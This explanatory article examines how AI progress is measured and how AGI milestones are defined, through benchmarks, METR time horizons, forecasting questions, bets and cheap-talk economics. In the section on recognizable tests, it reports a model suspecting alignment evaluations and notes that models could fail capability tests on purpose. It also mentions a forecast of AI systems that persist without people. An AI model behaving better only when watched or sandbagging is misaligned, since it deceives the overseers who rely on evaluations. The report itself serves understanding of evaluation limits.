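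Scores in different columns should not be compared directly, because they come from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticized OpenAI's emphasis on the higher figure. Comparing 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent makes the new model look thirteen times better, but part of that gap comes from the change of harness. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large increase.

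ARC Prize said at launch that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The games have fixed rules, a definite end and no other players. A score near 100 percent shows that a model can learn small, closed environments about as efficiently as the people who mastered them, but not that it can run a project for a month or judge whether the project is a good idea.

A low score on the next version of ARC will need the same caution. ARC Prize aims to measure the "residual gap" between AI and people, so it looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for models. When models close one gap, the designers look for another. This is useful for research, but it nearly guarantees that models will score low on a new ARC benchmark at first, however capable they have become.

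Saturation can hide progress, as it did on MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark covering subjects from history to genetics. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the best-known models' scores rose from 43.9 percent in 2020 to 86.4 percent in 2023 and 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so an honest test-taker can't score much above 93 percent. Progress seemed to slow after 2023 because the exam had run out of questions that could detect it.

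### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) is closer to what OpenAI's Charter meant by AGI, because it measures work that somebody paid for. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent in October 2025 met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

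That is a sixteenfold increase in 13 months. But a client doesn't know in advance which projects will turn out well and has to check all of them, so the increase doesn't mean that AI can replace 41 percent of freelancers.

The economic meaning of a score on this index depends on facts that the index doesn't record. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, an AI attempt costs $20, and the client spends $100 worth of time checking it. If the attempt fails, the client hires the freelancer. At a success rate of 2.5 percent, trying the AI first costs an average of $705, which is more than hiring the freelancer directly. At 41.3 percent, the average is about $470. The break-even point is 20 percent, almost exactly GPT-6 Astra's score. It would be much lower if checking were cheaper, and there might be no break-even point if the client couldn't see the AI's errors, such as a subtle flaw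 in a building plan.

Freelance projects also differ from most work in that clients can send them to a stranger with a written brief. This makes them suitable for a test, but most of a hospital administrator's work can't be handed over that way. Even a score above 50 percent would not establish that a system outperforms people at "most economically valuable work", although a score of 2.5 percent was decent evidence that it didn't.

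### How a time horizon works

Percentages on different benchmarks have no common unit. In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, proposed using human working time as one. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the horizon is not how long a model can work unattended. A model may need only a few minutes for a job that takes a programmer two hours.

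METR pays programmers and other specialists to do the tasks, times them, and averages the successful times using the geometric mean. Models then attempt each task several times, and software usually marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Until late 2026, METR used a set of 228 tasks, ranging from questions that take a second to engineering problems that take up to about 30 hours.

Models usually pass the short tasks and fail the long ones, with a blurry region in between. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve through these results:

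P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon and s is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the probability is exactly one half. Every halving of the task's length adds s to the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. (METR writes the curve with natural logarithms throughout, which changes the number for the slope but not the curve.)

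If a model has a horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling, the tasks it completes 80 percent of the time are about 48 minutes long. An 80 percent success rate means odds of four to one. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, and dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.31, which is how many times four hours must be halved to reach 48 minutes.

The same curve gives a 99 percent chance of success only on tasks of a little over a minute, and a 12 percent chance on a 40-hour task. The model would fail nearly a quarter of one-hour tasks, though an employer who hears "four-hour horizon" may expect an assistant that can take over half a day's work. A second model with the same horizon and a slope of 1.2 would have an 80 percent horizon of about 1 hour 48 minutes and would be much more useful for routine work.

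A 50 percent chance of success is also an average, and a model's chance on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

### What the horizons have been

On METR's chart, according to Lee, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in 2023, o1 40 minutes in late 2024, GPT-5 about 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026. For a long time the horizon doubled every six or seven months.

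By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Its uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 spanned 5 to 66 hours. When a model passes nearly every task, a time-horizon test can't set an upper limit on its score, since the model's limit could be just past the longest tasks or far beyond them. Saturation on MMLU instead leaves scores bunched near the maximum. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. METR put a notice on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

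In January, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which includes much longer tasks. They write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites The Information, recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

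A doubling time of 3.6 months means a tenfold increase in a year, compared with a little over threefold for a doubling time of seven months. In April, Lee had projected from the slower trend that models would reach week-long tasks in 2027, but they reached them in 2026.

### Disputes over the tasks and the clock

The main objection to time horizons is that the tasks are not typical of human work. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR chose self-contained tasks that a program can mark. Developers can train models intensively on this sort of work because automatic marking supplies the reward signal. So the chart might show very fast progress on work that machines can check, but be weak evidence of progress on anything else.

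METR accepts much of this criticism. It doesn't claim that a model with an eight-hour horizon could automate an eight-hour job. Its human testers start each task without knowing the project, like a new hire or a contractor, and would take longer than an employee who knew it. METR has also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. But it replies that in other domains it examined, horizons were higher or lower but grew exponentially at similar rates. If that holds generally, the choice of tasks affects the length of a model's horizon more than how fast horizons grow.

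The November update tests the objection more directly, with tasks that call for judgment. One asked models to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. On the other task, grading philosophical arguments, models did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, the critic of AGI milestones, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. Two tasks can't establish how wide the gap is, but they suggest that a model with a week-long horizon in software can lack a skill that METR's employees use regularly.

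The times recorded for humans are another source of error. METR (2026) estimates that 80 percent of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The factor was four for estimates by researchers or experts, which METR used when it had no usable times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29 percent of tasks lack valid measured times.

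The choice of curve also affects a model's estimated horizon, sometimes in odd ways. When METR's analyst changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled. The few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower. Without them, it became steeper and crossed the 50 percent line sooner. METR found that reasonable alternative curves lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent. It considers the choice of tasks an even larger source of uncertainty.

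The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If METR had overestimated every task's length by half, correcting the error would shrink every horizon in proportion and leave the doubling time unchanged. An error that grew with the length of the task would be more serious. ErnestScribbler suspects there is one, because METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger programmers, and has asked METR for the data to check.

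Nguyen and Fithian raise a subtler problem. A straight line on METR's chart treats each doubling of task length as an equal step, and they tested whether it is one by letting the data determine how hard tasks of each length were for AI. Between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rose at all. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential growth in horizons, but human minutes turn out to be an imperfect ruler for difficulty. (This is the question of construct validity again.)

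Human time may also stop being a practical unit. Lee calculates that METR would have to pay at least $8,000 for one person's attempt at one 160-hour task, and doubts that many good programmers would take a month off to do it. An online discussion involving METR staff, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, adds that most tasks of 16 hours or more are not fully self-contained. A month of work normally includes asking colleagues questions and changing the plan. If METR removes these parts to make the test fair, the task no longer resembles real work, but if they stay, two people may do such different things that their times aren't comparable.

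### Combining benchmarks into an index

A capability index solves a different problem, which is that no benchmark stays useful for long. MMLU separated the models of 2021 and not those of 2025, while a test hard enough for 2025 would have given every model of 2021 a score near zero. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, link the tests through models that took more than one of them, much as chess statisticians compare players of different generations through the opponents they shared. Their formula is:

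expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is a slope that measures how sharply the benchmark separates models. A computer searches for the values of all three that best reproduce the models' actual scores. The curve has the same logistic shape as METR's, but difficulty is estimated from the models' results rather than from how long the tasks take people.

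In a hypothetical example, an easy benchmark has difficulty 0, a hard one has difficulty 3, and both have a slope of 1. Three models have capabilities of 1, 3 and 5.

| Capability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 50% |
| 5 | 99% | 88% |

The models are equally far apart. On the easy benchmark alone, progress would seem to have nearly stopped after the second model, so the index gives more weight to the test that still distinguishes them.

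The index is good for ranking models, including models that never took the same test, and for comparing rates of improvement. It has no point marked AGI because its formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty value would leave all the predicted benchmark scores unchanged, so someone has to choose the numbers on the scale. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other model is placed relative to those two. The calculation doesn't refer to people, and Nguyen and Fithian write that the index gives up an external standard in exchange for being able to combine many benchmarks.

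Researchers could place people on the scale by giving them the same benchmarks, but they would again have to decide which people to test. A single score would also poorly describe someone who has excellent common sense but knows little chemistry, and it has the same problem with AI models, whose abilities are also uneven.

Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast in the two years up to the end of 2025 as in the two years before, with the faster growth starting in April 2024. It also reports that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 percent from October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with developers' greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts.

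Two differently built measures agree that progress has sped up, which is fairly persuasive, but they are less informative about how much. In Epoch AI's list, the leading score rose by 16.6 points a year between GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 and Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. If the earlier period starts with Google's GLaM in December 2021, its rate was 7.8 points a year, so the rate later roughly doubled. If it starts with GPT-3.5, released three months after GLaM, its rate was only 4.2 points a year, so the rate later quadrupled. Scores for early models are very uncertain (GLaM's range runs from 89 to 116), so any estimate of the acceleration is too.

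Progress may have accelerated again since then. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a METR study of Anthropic, which found that the pace of the company's progress on the index had roughly doubled since October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

### Familiar questions and recognizable tests

All these measures assume that a model does about as well on a test as on similar work elsewhere. Contamination, or prior exposure to test material, breaks that assumption. Keeping the questions private prevents the simplest form, but ARC Prize thinks a newer form occurred despite its precautions. A developer, or a model, can generate millions of puzzles in the style of the public examples, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The private questions then closely resemble the training puzzles, even though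 the exact questions are new.

ARC Prize's evidence comes from a run of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of its grid-puzzle benchmark. The model received the puzzles as grids of digits, and the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colors. Its reasoning nevertheless labeled 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching the benchmark's color code. ARC Prize concluded that such puzzles were well represented in the training data, but did not claim to know whether Google had included them deliberately.

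In November 2026, Inkling 2 Small, a small model from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 percent on the pattern puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6 percent on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Familiarity with the older puzzles would explain the difference, but so would the fact that exploring a game is harder than completing a pattern.

Scores that suggest a model was trained on the test tasks can also have an innocent explanation. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon dropped by 40 percent, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on those tasks. METR was inclined to believe this, because the drop came mostly from a few optimization problems, and the model was generally good at problems of that type. An outsider with only the scores couldn't have told whether the model had trained on the public tasks or was just good at that type of problem.

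Models can also recognize that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96 percent of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model that suspects a test might behave better than it otherwise would, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while the tests lasted.

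A model's ability to recognize a test is a serious flaw in tests of good behavior, because a model that behaves well under observation may not do so otherwise. The effect is probably smaller for tests of ability. ARC Prize tells models outright that they are playing a game and should win, and a model can't solve a game just by knowing that it is being scored. However, a model that had some reason to appear weak could fail on purpose, so a capability score is more reliable evidence of what a model can do than of what it can't.

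### One model against every proposed test

The AGI Society, which runs an academic conference and a journal on the subject, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* on 10 September 2026, after executives at OpenAI and the chip maker Nvidia had spoken of AGI's arrival. The paper compares GPT-6 Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. It starts from the position that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

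The list includes very different tests. In Alan Turing's imitation game, a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. In Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test, a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. The Nilsson test requires a machine to do the jobs that people get paid for. The list also includes video games, self-driving cars and ten tasks from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage.

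GPT-6 Astra did well on some modern benchmarks, including 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It scored much lower on others, with 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, 57.2 percent on the broad academic exam Humanity's Last Exam, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. Many of the older tests had never been tried on the model. The AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain.

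The comparison is inconclusive, and much of its value is in showing where results are missing. It also helps readers avoid crediting one system with the work of several, which is easy to do when results arrive quickly. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model stronger than Astra had found the proof, and Astra formalized and verified it. An argument that "AI" can now do mathematics, games and office work may likewise combine the abilities of several systems, whereas a claim of AGI is normally about one.

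### Relative and absolute measurement

Tests are much better at showing that models have improved than at showing how capable they are. Most of the errors described above partly cancel when a researcher compares two models under the same conditions. A harness that discards reasoning handicaps both models, and if the time recorded for a task is wrong, it is equally wrong for both. GPT-6 Astra is a better model than GPT-5.6 Sol whatever ARC-AGI-3 measures, and the finding that time horizons are doubling holds even if the horizons themselves are quite uncertain.

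An absolute claim about a model, such as "this model is at human level", requires a fixed reference point other than the performance of other models. ARC-AGI-3, the Remote Labor Index and the time horizon each have one because people did the same tasks, but the Epoch index does not. These comparisons with people apply only to the tasks tested, and a general level can't be calculated from them. With its memory features on, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than ARC Prize's human baseline on 96 percent of game levels, and it matched professionals on about a fifth of freelance projects.

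Nobody has a register of cognitive tasks from which to draw a fair sample. Pollsters can draw one from a country's population because they know roughly who lives there. Test designers choose tasks for other reasons, which can bias results in either direction. METR long needed tasks that a program could mark, which are the ones developers find easiest to train for, so its time horizons probably overstate the models' abilities. ARC Prize looks for tasks that people find easy and models don't, so its new benchmarks understate what models can do. Without a fair sample, developers and critics can each choose the test that suits their claims.

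## What forecasts and bets reveal about definitions

A company can say for years that AGI is near without anyone being able to show that it is wrong, but forecasters and bettors need resolution criteria, which are rules written in advance for what will count as the event and who decides. For "Will it rain tomorrow?" the criteria might be that a named weather station records at least 0.2 millimeters between one midnight and the next. For AGI, people have tried exam scores, votes, panels of judges and an Atari game.

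### What makes a good criterion

A useful criterion is clear, hard to satisfy by a trick, and close to what people care about, but it is difficult to write one that is all three.

*2025 in AI predictions*, a collection that scores forecasts for that year, rated Elon Musk's prediction that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" by then "mostly false", noting that AI's uneven abilities made the forecast difficult to judge. The programmer Victor Taelin had offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as a program that could prove theorems in a proof assistant, which is software that checks proofs, as competently as he could. The collection rated his prediction "false". Taelin's criterion was much clearer than Musk's, but a program could have met it without being able to do ordinary tasks such as booking a train ticket.

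Any criterion of the form "an AI does this for the first time" can be met by a trick. In 1984 a publisher released *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a book of odd prose by a program called Racter. A bet on when a computer would first write a published book would have been settled that year, even though people bought the book as a curiosity.

Some forecasters define a milestone by what a company would do. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) uses the term "Automated Coder" for an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. This definition is close to what people care about, and a flashy demonstration wouldn't satisfy it. But companies are unlikely to face that choice, so outsiders would have to guess what the leading one would do.

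### How wording moves the date

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave even odds by 2047. They asked the others the same question about every occupation instead of every task, and the combined forecast gave even odds by 2116.

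An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Grace and colleagues had assigned the questions at random, so the two groups presumably held much the same beliefs about AI. Perhaps people pictured something small when they read "task" and a job like surgeon when they read "occupation". The question about occupations also followed questions about particular jobs, which may have affected the answers. A newspaper could have cited this survey to report that researchers expected human-level AI either by the middle of this century or early in the next, depending on which question it used.

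The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a more careful attempt, from April and May 2026. Its panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
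- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI in this sense would exist before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. Headlines often omit the condition that AGI arrives this century. Including the 20 percent chance that it doesn't, the experts' figures imply about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, and even odds only around 2057.

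Because this definition uses the word "every", an AI could beat nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers and still not be AGI if it was better than only 80 percent of hostage negotiators. A footnote in the same article instead defines AGI as a system that beats the top human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard of skill across a narrower range of work, so a system could meet either definition without meeting the other.

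Nobody is going to test an AI in every occupation, so the Forecasting Research Institute counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of its panelists agree that it exists. This is practical, but it means that panelists are predicting one another's opinions, and such forecasts are easy to misreport. The institute had to correct an earlier report, *Introducing LEAP*, after an error involving a question of this type. Expecting 30 percent of colleagues to say that progress was rapid is different from giving rapid progress a 30 percent chance.

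### The Marcus-Brundage bet

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, also left people to decide the outcome of their bet. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024, sets out ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Both agreed that completing eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality.

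Four of the tasks are things an ordinary adult might do:

- follow a new film
- answer questions about a new novel
- write a short biography or obituary without making things up
- pick up an unfamiliar video game

Two of the tasks, writing a sound legal brief and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, need professional skill. The last four are at the limit of human ability: writing a Pulitzer-caliber book, writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, making a Nobel-caliber discovery, and converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. An AI that did the first six would still need to do two of these four.

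At odds of ten to one, Brundage would need about a 91 percent chance of winning to break even. But both men have promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities, and they are mostly staking their reputations. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 percent chance. Forecasters on the site also gave a 96 percent chance that AI would manage more than two of Marcus's proposed tasks before 2030, so their doubts were more about the deadline and the pass mark than about whether AI could do the tasks.

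Marcus and Brundage had to revise their criteria almost immediately. They added that the obituaries must match those in the *New York Times*. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, they limited the proofs to ones that build on results already in computer-readable libraries, or that need only a set number of extra pages of reading, which they left "TBA". An AI must convert all 20 papers to pass. The judges have broad discretion over the rest, including how general the winning system or systems are.

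In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote on 3 September that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. This count, by one of the bettors, is out of date, because OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof within days. The proof bears on two of the tasks, the Nobel-caliber discovery and the conversion of proofs. The judges would have to decide whether a theorem can be Nobel-caliber, since mathematics has no Nobel Prize. One converted proof falls short of the twenty required, but it makes a score of zero look less certain.

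The consultancy Forrester objects in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence than to AGI, and accuses critics of moving the goalposts. The first complaint is fair, since hardly anyone writes a Pulitzer-caliber book. The second is weaker, because Marcus and Brundage published their list 20 months before GPT-6 Astra came out. Written criteria let anyone check whether the standard has changed.

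### The Metaculus questions

Metaculus hosts two well-known questions about general AI. In July 2026, the median forecast was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" system and November 2030 for the first "general" one.

A weakly general system must do four things. It must pass a Turing test of the kind used in the Loebner Prize, a defunct chatbot contest, and work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to in the Winograd Schema Challenge. It must also score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four as done in February 2026: the Turing test by GPT-4.5, the pronouns by GPT-3 and the SAT by GPT-4.

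But Mollick lists three models, and the rules require "a single unified software system". GPT-4.5 could probably have done the work of the older two, but somebody would have to show it. The rules also require that the training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than that, and outsiders can't count them. On a strict reading of the rules, it is uncertain whether any of the three achievements counts.

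People on Manifold, a site where users bet play money, argued about the same points. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one user bet against it because of the Atari game and the single-system rule. Another refused to bet because the answer depended on agreement among "industry experts", whom this user considered biased. When the market opened, the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was October 2025. By July 2026 the forecast date was almost two years later, although models had improved enormously. The most likely explanation is that the question requires a public demonstration, and developers have little reason to spend money on one involving a 1984 video game. Marcus and Brundage avoided this problem by asking whether a task is feasible at a modest cost, but that gives their judges more to argue about.

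The question about general AI is harder to satisfy. According to a copy of the rules on Longterm Wiki, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges use text, images and audio to try to identify it as a machine, and Metaculus staff decide whether the test was good enough. It also needs robotic skills, such as assembling a model car from instructions. Even so, traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* saw a 76 percent chance that the system that meets these requirements wouldn't deserve to be called AGI. Only seven people traded, and the market's creator will settle it by whether he or she feels comfortable calling the system AGI.

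### Separating definitions from beliefs

In September 2026, the heads of AI at two large companies said that AGI had arrived or was arriving. The AGI Society pointed out that they gave no definition, test or threshold. Four months before those claims, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AGI in 2050.

People who disagree about whether AGI already exists mostly disagree about its definition. GPT-6 Astra matched professionals on about a fifth of freelance projects, so it doesn't outperform the 90th percentile of workers in every office occupation. Someone could accept that and still call it AGI under a looser definition.

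Some disputes about whether AGI has arrived also involve disagreement about the future. Around the start of 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball said that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed, but thought the term too watered down to be worth much argument. Cotra proposed another milestone, a "self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems that could keep running and copying themselves indefinitely after every human had died. They would have to maintain power stations, mine quartz and manufacture chips. Cotra thinks this might happen within five years and more likely than not will within ten, and suspects that many people who say AGI is already here would find that forecast crazy. If so, Cotra expects far more from the next decade than they do.

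| Forecast | What has to be possible | Median or even-odds date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes two language tests, a school exam and an Atari game | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a long Turing test, builds a model car and passes tests of knowledge and programming | 2030 |
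| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | AI survives and multiplies without people | Before 2036 |

The gap between the last two rows comes from different beliefs about how fast AI will improve, and definitions can't explain it. AI systems that could run mines and chip factories on their own could presumably also do most office work, yet Cotra expects them at least 14 years before the panel's date for office work alone.

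A researcher can isolate belief by putting the same question to different people. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports an August survey in which Anthropic asked the public and its own staff when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, and Anthropic told respondents to ignore whether anyone would actually use AI for them. Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a detailed Korean summary, gives the samples as 10,980 American adults and 1,334 employees.

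The staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do. But 91 percent of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39 percent of the public. More than half the staff thought AI could do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of American workers. Both groups saw a similar link between AI doing more of their work and higher unemployment, so they don't seem to have different theories of the labor market.

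The agreement about today's AI suggests that both groups understood most of the questions the same way, which would make the gap mainly one of belief. This is least certain for the Nobel question, because if nearly everyone thinks AI can't do something yet, people with lenient and strict standards will give the same answer about today but different answers about 2030. The comparison has other flaws. Park notes that the public could answer "don't know", which 12 to 21 percent did depending on the question, while the staff could only skip it. Anthropic's employees use AI all day, but they also chose to work at a company that expects a great deal of it.

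Beliefs also change quickly. In *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026), every forecaster who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, whereas only one moved a date earlier in 2025. When one person's forecast changes, it is usually because their beliefs have changed, unless they have quietly changed what they mean by AGI.

### Passing the test without the consequences

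Precise questions let people check a forecast's progress early, which they can't do with a forecast of AGI in 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026, as measured by METR. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already close to the median forecast, with more than seven months left in the year.

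Even forecasters scoring their own predictions can find it hard to tell whether they came true. Cotra had predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. The prediction seemed clearly wrong after AI proved dozens of theorems that summer, but Cotra concluded in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that the matter was more ambiguous.

A precise criterion can also be met without the changes people expected to come with it. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered an even bet to people who thought AGI was close. They would win if at most one of several listed events, such as an AI scoring above 80 percent on every subject in the MMLU exam, happened before 2026. By early 2025, traders in the Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gave them an 8 percent chance, yet people were still arguing about whether AGI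 was close.

When this happens, it is reasonable to replace the criterion with a harder one if the old test turned out to measure something narrow, as the SAT did, but less so if people have merely got used to an AI doing what they once thought important. Forecasters could tell these cases apart more easily if, when they wrote each criterion, they also wrote down what they expected to follow from an AI meeting it.

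The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts about AI's impact separately from AGI. On average, they gave a 70 percent chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as electricity. Their answers about AGI imply only about a 20 percent chance that it will exist by 2039. Most of them evidently expect AI to transform society before it meets the panel's definition of AGI, so a government that waited for that definition to be met would probably act too late.

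## Why a developer might prefer a vague milestone, according to economic theory

Forecasters and bettors have to say precisely what they mean by AGI, but a developer reporting on its own progress doesn't. The developer knows more about its systems than its listeners do, and it usually wants something from them, such as money, customers or lighter regulation. Economists have modeled this kind of situation since the 1970s and have found several reasons why a well-informed company might speak vaguely, some of which involve no deception.

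### Cheap talk

In economics, cheap talk is communication that costs nothing to send and that nobody can check. "We are getting close to AGI" fits this description well. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In it, a sender who knows some fact sends a message about it to a listener, who then makes a decision that affects them both.

In the textbook version, the fact is a number between 0 and 1, which here represents a developer's true progress toward some goal. The listener, here an investor, starts out thinking every value equally likely and wants to estimate the number correctly. The investor's loss is the square of the error, so an error of 0.2 is four times as bad as an error of 0.1. The developer wants the investor's estimate to be too high by a fixed amount b, called the bias, which both sides know.

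investor's loss = (estimate − truth)²

developer's loss = (estimate − truth − b)²

Exact reports aren't reliable here. If b is 0.1 and the investor believes whatever the developer reports, a developer at 0.5 will report 0.6. An investor who expects this will subtract 0.1, so the developer will report 0.7, and the two never settle. A lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of an adviser who favors military intervention and so tells the president that a conflict is very serious.

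A developer that would exaggerate an exact number may still report a rough category honestly. Suppose it says only "early" or "advanced", and everyone understands the boundary to be 0.3. An investor who hears "early" estimates 0.15, the middle of the range from 0 to 0.3, and one who hears "advanced" estimates 0.65. A developer at 0.2 would like an estimate of 0.3. Saying "early" makes the estimate 0.15 too low, but saying "advanced" makes it 0.35 too high, so the developer tells the truth. A developer at exactly 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so it has no preference. With any other boundary, some developers would do better by lying.

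The same condition fixes every boundary when there are more categories. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, derives the rule:

next boundary = 2 × this boundary − previous boundary + 4b

Each category is therefore 4b wider than the one below it. For N categories to fill the scale, the lowest must have a width of 1/N − 2b(N − 1). That width must be positive, so 2bN(N − 1) must be less than 1. When b is 0.02, this product is 0.8 for five categories and 1.2 for six, so there can be at most five categories.

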